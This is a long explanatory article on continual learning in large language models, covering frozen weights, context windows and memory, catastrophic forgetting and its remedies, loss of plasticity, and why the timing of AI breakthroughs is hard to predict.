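# Continual learning in large language models and the unpredictable timing of AI breakthroughs

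## What it means for a model to keep learning, and what counts as a breakthrough

A large language model, the kind of program at the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of text, and that training ends before release. The released model can then answer millions of people without any of those exchanges changing it. Continual learning means gaining lasting new knowledge or skill from a stream of experience without losing old abilities. Human workers do this on the job, but language models in their ordinary commercial form do it only with outside help, if at all.

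Many researchers regard the inability to keep learning after release as a main gap between AI systems and human workers, and some have predicted when it will close. Those predictions raise three questions: why learning after release is hard, why it is hard to predict when it will arrive, and how earlier predictions about the timing of AI advances turned out. The answers depend on what counts as learning and what counts as its arrival, and writers on the subject disagree about both.

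To illustrate the disagreement, suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant on Monday for a quarterly sales summary, and the assistant puts January to March in the first quarter. The accountant says that the firm's financial year begins in April, and the assistant gets the next table right. On Friday the accountant asks for the same kind of summary in a new conversation, and the assistant puts January to March in the first quarter again.

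### How a model is made, and why the error comes back

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. During training the program takes in a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and compares this with the token that actually follows. The result is the loss, a number that is high when the right token had a low probability. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight, and the training program moves each weight a little way downhill:

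new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

After an enormous number of such steps, the weights hold grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. This first stage is called pretraining. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted further based on how the results score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this stage with teaching Anthropic's models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

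Then the developer freezes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. During deployment, when people use the model, the program only reads the weights. When the accountant types a correction, the computer calculates a reply without changing them. Praise has no more effect than correction, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction in the online AI publication Transformer, points out. The developer may collect such feedback, which might include the accountant's remark about April, then train a new version on it, test that version and release it some months later.

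This was still the normal arrangement in late 2026. Downes (2026) called it normal in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* on 27 November, while commenting on a research paper that departs from it.

### Where the correction can sit

Monday's second table was right because the correction was in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The window holds the conversation so far, any attached documents and any instructions from the developer. Each reply depends on all of this text, so one sentence about April can change the output without changing the weights. This is called in-context learning, which OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. A new conversation starts without the old text, so Friday's doesn't include the sentence about April.

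The accountant could keep the same conversation open for a while. By early 2026 several models had context windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels' worth. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two limits. The window is finite, and how well models use information in a long text depends on where it appears. Products get around the first limit by replacing older text with a summary. However, a summary can leave out the reason for an earlier decision, and the model may then reverse it without saying so.

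External memory is another way to carry the correction over to Friday. The software around the model saves the line "this firm's financial year starts in April" to a file or database. When the next conversation starts, the software finds the line and pastes it into the context window. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* compares this arrangement to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones, and relies on diaries and notebooks. The method works only if the software retrieves the right note. If Friday's request mentions only "Q1 revenue" and the search does not connect this with "financial year", the software misses the note and the model repeats the error.

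*Learning on the Job* (Tablan and Taylor, 2026) tested how much such notes help a model with frozen weights. After each episode, the system turned the feedback into short, plain-language rules and stored them. The feedback was only success or failure in one condition and a correction like the accountant's in another. A baseline could look up a fixed set of documents but kept no memory of its own episodes. All three started at the same level of performance. Over repeated trials, the two learning conditions improved as rules accumulated, while the baseline stayed flat. This happened with both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model also beat its own baseline when it used the rules the other had accumulated, so the gain plainly came from the notes. Both researchers work for a firm called The Memory Company and have an interest in the result, so an independent replication is desirable.

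Suppose instead that the correction went into the weights. A training step would use the accountant's remark as an example, and on Friday the model would produce April without fetching a note. But the model uses the same weights for everything else, so a change that fixes the quarter can damage unrelated abilities. When the damage is sharp, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The same weights also serve other customers, many of whom start their fiscal year in January, so the firm would need its own copy of the model or its own small set of added weights. The change would also be harder to undo than a note, which anyone can delete. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

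Hou and colleagues arrange the options by distance from the core of the model. Weights are the hardest to change and give the most stable recall. External memory is easy to write and inspect, but the model has to retrieve its contents each time it needs them. The context window is the fastest to change, but its contents are lost soonest. A note seems clearly suitable for a single fact about April. It is less clear that a note would work for what the accountant has picked up over ten years, such as a sense for which figures look wrong, because the accountant could probably not write that down.

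### Two definitions of continual learning

On the narrow definition, a model learns continually only if its weights change during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses this definition and explicitly excludes chat memory and document retrieval. It is concerned about safety testing, because if the weights keep changing, the model in use after six months is no longer the one that the testers examined.

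The broad definition covers any lasting gain in competence, wherever it is stored. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from UC Berkeley, defines continual learning as the problem of increasing competence as the world changes. In its notation a learner goes through stages numbered k, each with its own training data Dₖ, and between stages applies an update U:

θₖ = Uₖ(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

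Here θ stands for the learner's whole state. The update may change weights, attach extra ones, rewrite the standing instructions, write to a memory or do nothing. After every stage, the researchers test the learner on all the stages, old and new, and use the scores to decide whether it has learned.

Even under the broad definition, Hou and colleagues require a change to persist before it counts as learning. A model that works longer on Friday's request, or drafts five tables and picks the best, may get the quarter right. But if the system is unchanged after the request, it has only done more computation. By the same test, Monday's correction does not count as learning once its conversation has closed.

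The classical meaning of continual learning in research differs slightly from both of these. Hou and colleagues explain that it did mean changing weights, but in a training stage before deployment. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* gives the two textbook conditions: the data change over time, and the learner cannot freely go back to past data. It also distinguishes continual learning, which must preserve performance on old tasks while learning new ones, from transfer learning, which reuses old knowledge for a new task even if performance on the old task suffers.

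Many disputes over whether the problem is solved, or close to it, are about which definition to use. If the accountant's assistant gets Friday's table right because it has a working notes file, it has learned something under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. The essay *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* is more doubtful, arguing that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones.

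Experiments can test this part of the dispute. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a method that only rewrote the model's instructions. The model gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after the next stage, on biology. So a system can lose an ability without any change to its weights. The researchers concluded that methods of this kind are insufficient in most of the settings they tried. However, they used a model with 8 billion weights, and a much stronger model might make better use of the same instructions.

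Some real products fall between the definitions. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into scores, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the new version. Use does change the weights, but each version is frozen while people work with it. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that no one yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale, and it treats rapid new versions as a matter of how often a company releases models. Whether Composer is an exception depends on how short the interval between updates has to be. This retraining would not help the accountant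 much in any case, because one remark among billions of tokens can make the next version slightly better on average without correcting its assumption that the first quarter starts in January.

The same ambiguity affects forecasts. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but his wording left open which definition the solution would have to meet.

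### What counts as a jump

People who expect continual learning to matter often expect it to cause a capability jump, meaning a gain in what AI can do that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that period. Applying this definition requires a trend, such as the one tracked by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* recounts METR's older estimate that this length doubled every seven months.

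Suppose the best model today can do one-hour tasks, and the trend predicts two-hour tasks in seven months. A model that could do two-and-a-half-hour tasks by then would be good but unsurprising. A model that could do sixteen-hour tasks would be a jump by any reasonable standard, because task length would have doubled four times instead of once, which is 28 months of expected progress in seven.

Between those cases, whether a model counts as a breakthrough depends on the baseline. METR's updated estimate for more recent models is a doubling about every 3.5 months. On that trend, a four-hour model after seven months is exactly what was predicted, although it is twice as good as the old trend predicted. The choice of measure also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.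 But one of its four measures, based on coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

A trend can also steepen without any single jump. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, the loss falls by roughly 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. Measured over those nine months, the change easily qualifies as a jump in loss. It is weaker evidence of a jump in usefulness, because pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

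Continual learning might arrive gradually. The notes models keep could improve and the time between versions could shorten until models stopped repeating earlier mistakes. Nobody would then be able to identify the month in which the change happened.

### Four dates for one breakthrough

Even a clear breakthrough has several dates: when someone publishes the idea, when it works at scale, when a product containing it is released, and when people recognise its effect. These dates can be years apart. In 2020, researchers at Meta introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents from a database into the context window. According to Transformer, it interested mainly academics at the time because companies were focused on making models bigger. By early 2026 it was widely used.

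An idea can also have only the first of these dates. On December 31, 2024, Google researchers published Titans, a design in which a small memory module changes its own weights while the model is in use. Their largest experiment used a model with 760 million parameters, far smaller than commercial models, and *Are we in a continual learning overhang* reports no larger trial. People who date continual learning from the Titans paper and people who wait for it to appear in a product will give dates years apart, even if they agree on all the facts.

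The order is not fixed, either. A laboratory can have something working at scale long before it tells anyone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, picks out three points on charts that Anthropic released in December 2026. The points represent unreleased internal models from August, September and November, the last of which scored well above the best model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's break in trend likewise dates from February, but outsiders could see it only in November. Observers who date advances by product releases will tend to place them too late, while those who rely on papers may place them too early or miss them altogether.

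The paper that Downes was commenting on shows that the date of a first result does little to establish when a breakthrough happened. Jiajun Fan and colleagues built a 27-billion-parameter model that can adjust its own weights, and tested it by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair. Downes thought that people might one day cite the paper as a major turning point. But repairing deliberate damage is quite different from learning a firm's financial year over a working week, and at the end of November 2026 the paper was only days old.

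## From 1989: why neural networks forget, and the first remedies

Putting the accountant's correction into the weights is risky because the model uses the same weights for everything else. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen showed how bad the damage can be, in an experiment described in French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums containing a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, and then switched to 17 sums containing a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right.

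People usually forget less abruptly. Barnes and Underwood had taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. The volunteers lost the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to this one, and it again lost the old material abruptly. Ratcliff found the same in 1990 with networks of various types. Researchers had known for years that new training disturbs old knowledge, but tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

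The scoring may have made the loss look more complete than it was. An answer counted as forgotten if any of the network's outputs was more than 0.5 away from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. It often took very little time, which meant the network had retained some of what it learned. Later work found that this was not always true.

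### Forgetting with two weights

French traces the problem to shared weights, which are also what lets a network generalise from its training examples to new cases. Two weights are enough to show how it happens. Suppose a model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs

w1·x1 + w2·x2

Task A is to output 2 when the input is (1,1), and task B is to output 0 when the input is (1,0). The loss on each task is half the squared error, so its slope with respect to each weight is the error times that weight's input. Both weights start at zero. A's two inputs are equal, so training on A raises both weights by the same amount and stops at w = (1,1), where the output is 2.

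Next, the model trains on B alone. Its output on B is 1 and should be 0. B's second input is zero, so changing w2 doesn't affect the error. Training therefore leaves w2 at 1 and lowers w1 to 0. The weights end at (0,1), which gives the correct output on B but reduces the output on A from 2 to 1.

The weights (0,2) give 2 on A and 0 on B, so the model can do both tasks, and lack of capacity did not cause the forgetting. B's loss does not depend on w2, so training on B from (1,1) leaves w2 unchanged and ends at (0,1), which is as good as (0,2) for B.

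Comparing gradients shows when two tasks will interfere with each other. A gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight. The dot product of two gradients is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines interference as a negative dot product between the loss gradients of two examples, which means that a small gradient step that improves one makes the other worse. A positive dot product means transfer, where practice on one example helps with the other.

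At (1,1) A's error is zero, so its gradient is also zero and the first tiny step on B barely affects A. When w1 has fallen to 0.9, A's output is 1.9 and its gradient is (−0.1, −0.1), while B's gradient is (0.9, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is −0.09. Because it is negative, each further step on B increases A's error.

*Distal Interference* (2024) compares the gradients of the outputs rather than of the losses. In this model, those gradients are the inputs, (1,1) for A and (1,0) for B, and their dot product is 1. If A's input had been (0,1), the dot product would have been zero and training on B could not have affected A.

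One response is to reduce the overlap. French tried this in the early 1990s by training networks so that each input activated only a few units. Forgetting fell significantly as long as there were not too many patterns to learn, but the networks generalised less well to new examples. Riemer and colleagues likewise point out that the fewer weights two examples share, the less they can interfere with each other, but also the less they can help each other. An assistant that kept everything about each client in separate weights would never confuse two firms' financial years, but nothing it learned from one firm would help it with the next.

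### Replay, penalties and separate parameters

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, examples of B pull w1 down, examples of A push both weights up again, and training settles only at (0,2), where both errors are zero. Riemer and colleagues store old examples in a buffer of fixed size, chosen so that every example seen so far has the same chance of being in it. If the buffer holds 1,000 examples and the learner has seen 100,000, that chance is 1%. They always train on the current example as well, since it may never enter the buffer.

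The obvious objection is that old data must be stored. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would grow with each one. Privacy is another problem, since the accountant's clients may not want their books kept for retraining. Some designs therefore train a second model to generate imitations of the old data. Even so, replay has been hard to beat. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, GDumb, a very simple buffer-based method, outperformed many sophisticated ones on standard benchmarks.

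Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked mostly at DeepMind, wanted to protect old tasks without keeping their data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, stores two numbers for each weight after task A: its value, and an estimate of how much A depends on it. Training on B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on A, Fᵢ is its importance to A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

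The importance comes from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the full form:

F = E[ ∇log p(y|x,θ) · ∇log p(y|x,θ)ᵀ ]

where p(y|x,θ) is the probability the model assigns to answer y for input x, ∇ takes the slope for every weight, and E takes the average. The result has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. In practice researchers keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

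This shortcut matters in the two-weight example. Treat the model's output as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, and let the average run over the answers this curve predicts. Task A then gives a matrix in which all four entries are 1. The diagonal version keeps F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 1. With λ = 1, training on B minimises

½w1² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

The slope for w1 is w1 + (w1 − 1), which is zero at 0.5, and nothing moves w2 from 1, so the model stops at (0.5, 1). Its output is 1.5 on A, where it should be 2, and 0.5 on B, where it should be 0, so the error is 0.5 on each task. Plain training on B would have left an error of 1 on A, and not training would have left an error of 1 on B. The two errors add up to 1 whatever the value of λ, so changing λ only changes how that total is split between the tasks.

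With the full matrix, the penalty is ½(w1 + w2 − 2)². w1 can then fall without raising the penalty as long as w2 rises by the same amount, and training reaches (0,2). The diagonal entries show that A depends on each weight, but not that it depends only on their sum. In this model the full penalty equals A's loss exactly, so it has the same effect as replay. In a deep network it would only approximate that loss, and less accurately the further the weights moved.

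Other methods keep some of this information using fewer resources. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) restricts each update to directions that leave the outputs for old inputs unchanged. For A's input (1,1), that means lowering one weight by as much as the other rises. Training on B then moves the weights straight from (1,1) to (0,2).

The diagonal penalty did better on real networks than it does here. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that a large network has many equally good settings of its weights, so there is probably a solution to B close to the solution to A. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a new way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that treated all weights alike preserved the earlier tasks but left the network too little freedom to learn the next one. With elastic weight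 consolidation, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, giving it up to one point for each game it played at human level. With plain training, the agent never reached a total of one point, while the agent with the penalty learned several games. That agent also had a replay buffer for each game and a small number of game-specific parameters, so the penalty does not explain all of the improvement. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* adds that penalty methods tend to fail when new categories keep arriving and the model has to choose among all of them without being told which task it is on.

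Giving each task its own parameters avoids the conflict altogether. Progressive Networks add a new column of units for every task and freeze the old columns, whose outputs the new column can still use. Nothing overwrites task A, but the network grows with every task. PackNet keeps the network the same size. After each task, it removes some weights, freezes the rest, and uses the removed ones for the next task. In the two-weight model, it could remove w1 after task A, retrain w2 until it reached 2, and freeze it. Task B would then use w1, which can stay at 0.

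*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rates this family as the strongest at preventing forgetting, but notes that isolating tasks weakens transfer between them. Choosing the right parameters also often requires knowing which task is at hand. Low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights that developers add to a frozen language model, are a later form of the same idea.

### Two memory systems in the brain

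Replay has a counterpart in neuroscience. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) drew on the failures of artificial networks to propose an explanation in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. In their account, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, then repeatedly reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, alternating with other memories. Each repetition changes the connections in the neocortex only a little, and eventually the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

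On this theory, the neocortex has to learn slowly because it learns structure that many experiences share, and a large change after any one of them would disturb what it had already learned. The hippocampus compensates by learning fast. The theory later inspired the designs that generate imitation data for replay. An AI assistant's notes file is a little like the hippocampus, since it can take in a fact about April at once. But in an ordinary assistant with frozen weights, nothing then moves that fact gradually into the weights.

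The brain may have other protections as well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues were inspired by experiments on mice, in which learning a skill enlarged some of the connections between neurons. The enlarged connections survived later learning, and when experimenters selectively erased them, the mice lost the skill. A modelling study covered in The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) suggests that inhibiting particular dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, could let overlapping groups of neurons form without erasing existing memories.

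Animals can also forget this way. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if they had retained nothing of it. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. Similarly, an ordinary network keeps both tasks if it trains on them together.

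### Networks that stop learning

A continual learner needs both stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to keep learning. A learner that never forgot anything could still fail through what researchers call loss of plasticity.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a long series of simple tasks to demonstrate the problem. They randomly paired classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, was tested on 200 new images, and moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline would come from the network. Well-tuned networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they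 did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler kind that only computes weighted sums, and some did worse.

In another experiment, they kept all the old images in the training set, so forgetting could not explain any loss of accuracy. The network started with five classes of image and received five more at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, because the earlier training helped. After 40 classes its advantage began to shrink, and at 100 classes it was 5% less accurate than the network trained from scratch. A simulated ant learning to walk by reinforcement learning did much worse. Even when the ground never changed, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode.

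Many units in the networks had gone dormant, and others had become too similar to each other. A unit that outputs zero for every input also passes back a slope of zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. The random starting weights had given the networks a variety of units to build on, and long training gradually reduced that variety.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, restores a little of it at each step. All of this changes the weights, and it works as follows:

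1. Start with random weights, and give every hidden unit an age and a usefulness score of zero.
2. For each example, make a prediction, calculate the loss and adjust the weights in the usual way.
3. Add one to each unit's age. Update its usefulness score, which is a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
4. Among units past a minimum age, mark a tiny fraction for replacement. When the fractions add up to a whole unit, choose the least useful one.
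5. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's current output. Reset its age and score. The minimum age protects it until it has had time to become useful.

With 512 units in a layer and a replacement rate of one in 100,000, the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the decline in the experiment with 100 classes. The algorithm also did best of all the methods in the ImageNet experiment. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, also worked there, letting the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

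### Whether forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, now makes the much broader claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, as summarised in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start Oak Lab, which he co-founded with Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes Oak Lab as an attempt to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to be updated continuously.

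In their slides *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare called replay buffers an acknowledgement that deep learning does not work for continual learning, and said that better algorithms are not hard to find. In the abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton proposes that all parts of an agent should learn continually and that every weight should have its own learned step size. Presumably a weight that holds something valuable would end up with a small step size and barely change.

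The 2024 experiments showed a cure for loss of plasticity, which Dohare and colleagues explicitly distinguish from forgetting, and the experiment with 100 classes kept all the old data. They therefore do not establish that forgetting is curable. Individual step sizes would not fix the two-weight model either. B's slope for w2 is zero, so training on B alone can never raise w2 to 2, whatever the step size. The agent would have to meet A again or start with better features. An agent that keeps acting in the world often meets old tasks again, which helps Sutton's case, but an accountant's assistant may go a year between sets of year-end accounts.

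The opposite objection is that these experiments overstate the problems. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that common techniques already reduce them substantially, including weight decay and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep them in a range where units can respond. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. Combining layer normalisation with weight decay was highly effective across a range of tests, including Atari games.

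The evidence is less clear for normalisation than for weight decay. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse in their tests. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that layer normalisation preserved a network's ability to improve on its training data, but not reliably its performance on new data. Layer normalisation preserved both when combined with a method that pulls the weights back towards their starting state, or one that shrinks them and adds noise.

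The essay also suggests that sudden switches between tasks exaggerate the problem. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels for images, then repeatedly re-randomised some of the labels. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, while changing 10% made performance decline much faster. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found the same pattern on four benchmarks, two with images and two with text. One of their methods gradually replaces examples of the old task with examples of the new one.

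They were measuring the ability to learn, but gradual replacement also prevents forgetting in the two-weight model. While the training data still contain both tasks, the weights move to (0,2), and they stay there once only B is left because (0,2) already fits B. But this is a form of replay, since it requires examples of A to still be available when B arrives. It also differs from the accountant's case, where the correction arrives all at once.

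Perhaps the best argument against Sutton's diagnosis is that developers can train large language models in several stages on very different data. The essay points out that this would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the last or left it unable to learn. It credits size and pretraining, because new learning interferes less with old learning in larger networks, and pretrained networks forget less than those trained from scratch. McRae and Hetherington had already found this effect of pretraining in small networks in 1993. The essay does not say that the problems are entirely solved, and it describes the failure to build on earlier learning as the more serious gap.

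However, a training pipeline has only a few stages, and the developer plans them in advance and still has the old data. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that plasticity loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks, and in their experiments it was severe after 2,000. They could not run such a study on a large language model because even one training run would have cost millions of dollars. An assistant that learned from every client would face a number of tasks much closer to 2,000 than to the few stages of a pipeline.

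## 2020 to 2024: why language models were released with frozen weights

In early 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Each new task typically required thousands of examples, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. That May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that a large enough model could often do new tasks without fine-tuning. The paper's model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and could pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

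"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model by putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in its context window before a new case, without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one example and 71.2% after several. The last score was the highest at the time among systems that could not look up answers, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition once. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones, so developers could expect the method to improve as models grew.

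Because a model could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, updating its weights seemed less urgent. A company could run one frozen model for translators, programmers and accountants, and let each customer supply the examples. Nobody had to collect a large data set or wait for a training run, and a mistake in one customer's examples did not affect the others.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuned models were still much better on many tasks, and that GPT-3 did little better than guessing on some, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. They also could not tell how far GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples and how far the examples only showed it which of its existing skills to use. They reasoned that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, whereas the meaning of an invented word is probably new to the model. The accountant's assistant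 already knows that a financial year can begin in April and only has to apply the idea, but reporting rules that appeared after its training ended would be harder for it to handle.

### The price of a long prompt

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Longer windows required much more computation because of attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others in the text. In its plain form, attention compares every token with itself and all the earlier ones, which takes n(n+1)/2 comparisons for n tokens. That is about 2.1 million comparisons for 2,048 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text 488 times as long needs almost 240,000 times as many comparisons.

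Long prompts also take a lot of memory. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token in every layer. GPT-3 had 96 layers and each list would have 12,288 numbers, so at two bytes per number, each token takes up 4.7 megabytes. A full window of 2,048 tokens needs 9.7 gigabytes, and a million tokens would need 4.7 terabytes. Later designs made windows of a million tokens possible by greatly reducing the memory and computation required, but a long prompt still costs more than a short one. The customer also pays again whenever the software puts the same notes into a new conversation, while knowledge in the weights doesn't lengthen the prompt.

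The model also loses what it learned from its context when the conversation ends, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* states that there is no universal recipe for retaining it. Changing the weights therefore remained attractive after GPT-3, but doing so in a released product involved several obstacles. Much of the best evidence about these obstacles dates from after 2024.

### Whether bigger models forget less

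By 2023 researchers had measured catastrophic forgetting in language models. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained several models on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, writing sympathetic replies, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models on general abilities that the training did not cover. These are the results for one family of models, BLOOMZ, on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science and social science:

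| Weights | Score before | Score after five tasks | Average relative loss over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

Larger models forgot more, which surprised the researchers. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest model started only about two points above that and had little to lose, while the largest started eight points above and ended less than one point above. All four models lost practically everything the test could detect, and the largest lost the most because it started with the highest score. Luo and colleagues offer much the same explanation. On reading comprehension, where even the smallest model started well above 25%, forgetting rose from 18.0% at 1.1 billion weights to 27.6% at 3 billion,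 then dipped to 26.8% at 7.1 billion.

Other research suggests the opposite. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several studies in which larger, wider or pretrained networks forgot less, possibly because a larger network has more internal directions in which to represent things, so two tasks are less likely to share one. The paper also gives a recipe, described by Hou and colleagues, of raising the learning rate again at the start of the new training and mixing in a little of the old data. With this recipe, models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text and performed almost as well on the old text as before.

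At Apple, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, put the effect of size into a formula. They fine-tuned models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights, 1,500 times in all, and measured how much the loss on the original pretraining data rose:

rise in loss = A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the new data, and p is the share of old data in the training mix. The other letters are constants that depend on the subject of the new data. For scientific papers, they are A = 1523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens of new text and no old data, the formula gives a rise of 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. If 1% of the mix is old data, the smallest model's rise falls to 0.22. In this formula, adding 1%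 old data reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

Spare capacity probably explains part of the disagreement. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per weight, until it could hold little more. It could then improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without losing English, as long as the training penalised changes to its predictions on old material. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Commercial developers often train small models on enormous amounts of text because small models are cheaper to run, but those models may have the least room to learn anything later.

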